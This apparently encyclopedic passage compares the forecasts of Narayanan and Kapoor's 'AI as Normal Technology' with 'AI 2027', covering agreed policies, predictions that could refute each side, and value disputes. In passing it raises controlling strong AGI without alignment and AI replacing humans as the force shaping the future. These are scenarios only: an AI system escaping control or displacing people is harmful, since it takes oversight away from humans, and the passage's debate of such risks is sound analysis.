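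The other six agreements are mostly about policy. Both sides want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they don't want today's AI to control critical systems. These are incompletely theorized agreements, since the two sides expect very different futures. They left open whether self-improving AI would advance rapidly or be held back by a shortage of real-world data, and whether people could control strong AGI without solving alignment.

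The statement doesn't name any observation that both sides agree would show which of them is right. Some of its authors had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. They said they were still working on measurements that would help.

Without such measurements, evidence from the next few years may not favour either side. The lack of large economic effects so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but *AI 2027* also predicts that AI's effects will be gradual before strong AGI. Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. If that counts as new science, their shared forecast failed within a year.

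Each side has separately made a statement that could count against it. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, says it expects AI to begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, so a decade without one would be a serious failure for its forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI in the next decade.

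They also made a prediction that people can check sooner. Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, repeats their claim that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. In Wilson's comparisons, the best AI team trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The prediction has held so far, but a clear win for AI over well-equipped human teams would refute it.

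Some questions make sense to only one side. Scott Alexander and his co-authors on *AI 2027* ask Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, and see their not doing so as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios are meaningful only within the other worldview, because people and institutions could still bring about very different futures. Self-improvement is a crux for Alexander, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their essay because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. They warn that anyone who mixes the two accounts may end up with an inconsistent "hodgepodge". A crux score is of little use here because it requires both sides to accept the question.

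### Disagreements that no forecast resolves

People can disagree about the odds and still want the same policy. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

More accurate forecasts would not settle every dispute over AI policy, because people who agree on the odds can still want different policies. Suppose two officials think that delaying a powerful AI system by a year would reduce the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9%, but would also delay treatments that could save 100,000 patients. One opposes the delay because she refuses to let those patients die for such a small change in a speculative risk. The other thinks the delay is justified because extinction would also prevent all future generations from living.

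Rosenberg and colleagues note that some participants would not necessarily consider it bad if AI replaced humans as the main force shaping the future. Two people with different values might therefore both expect this by 2045 but disagree about whether anyone should try to prevent it.
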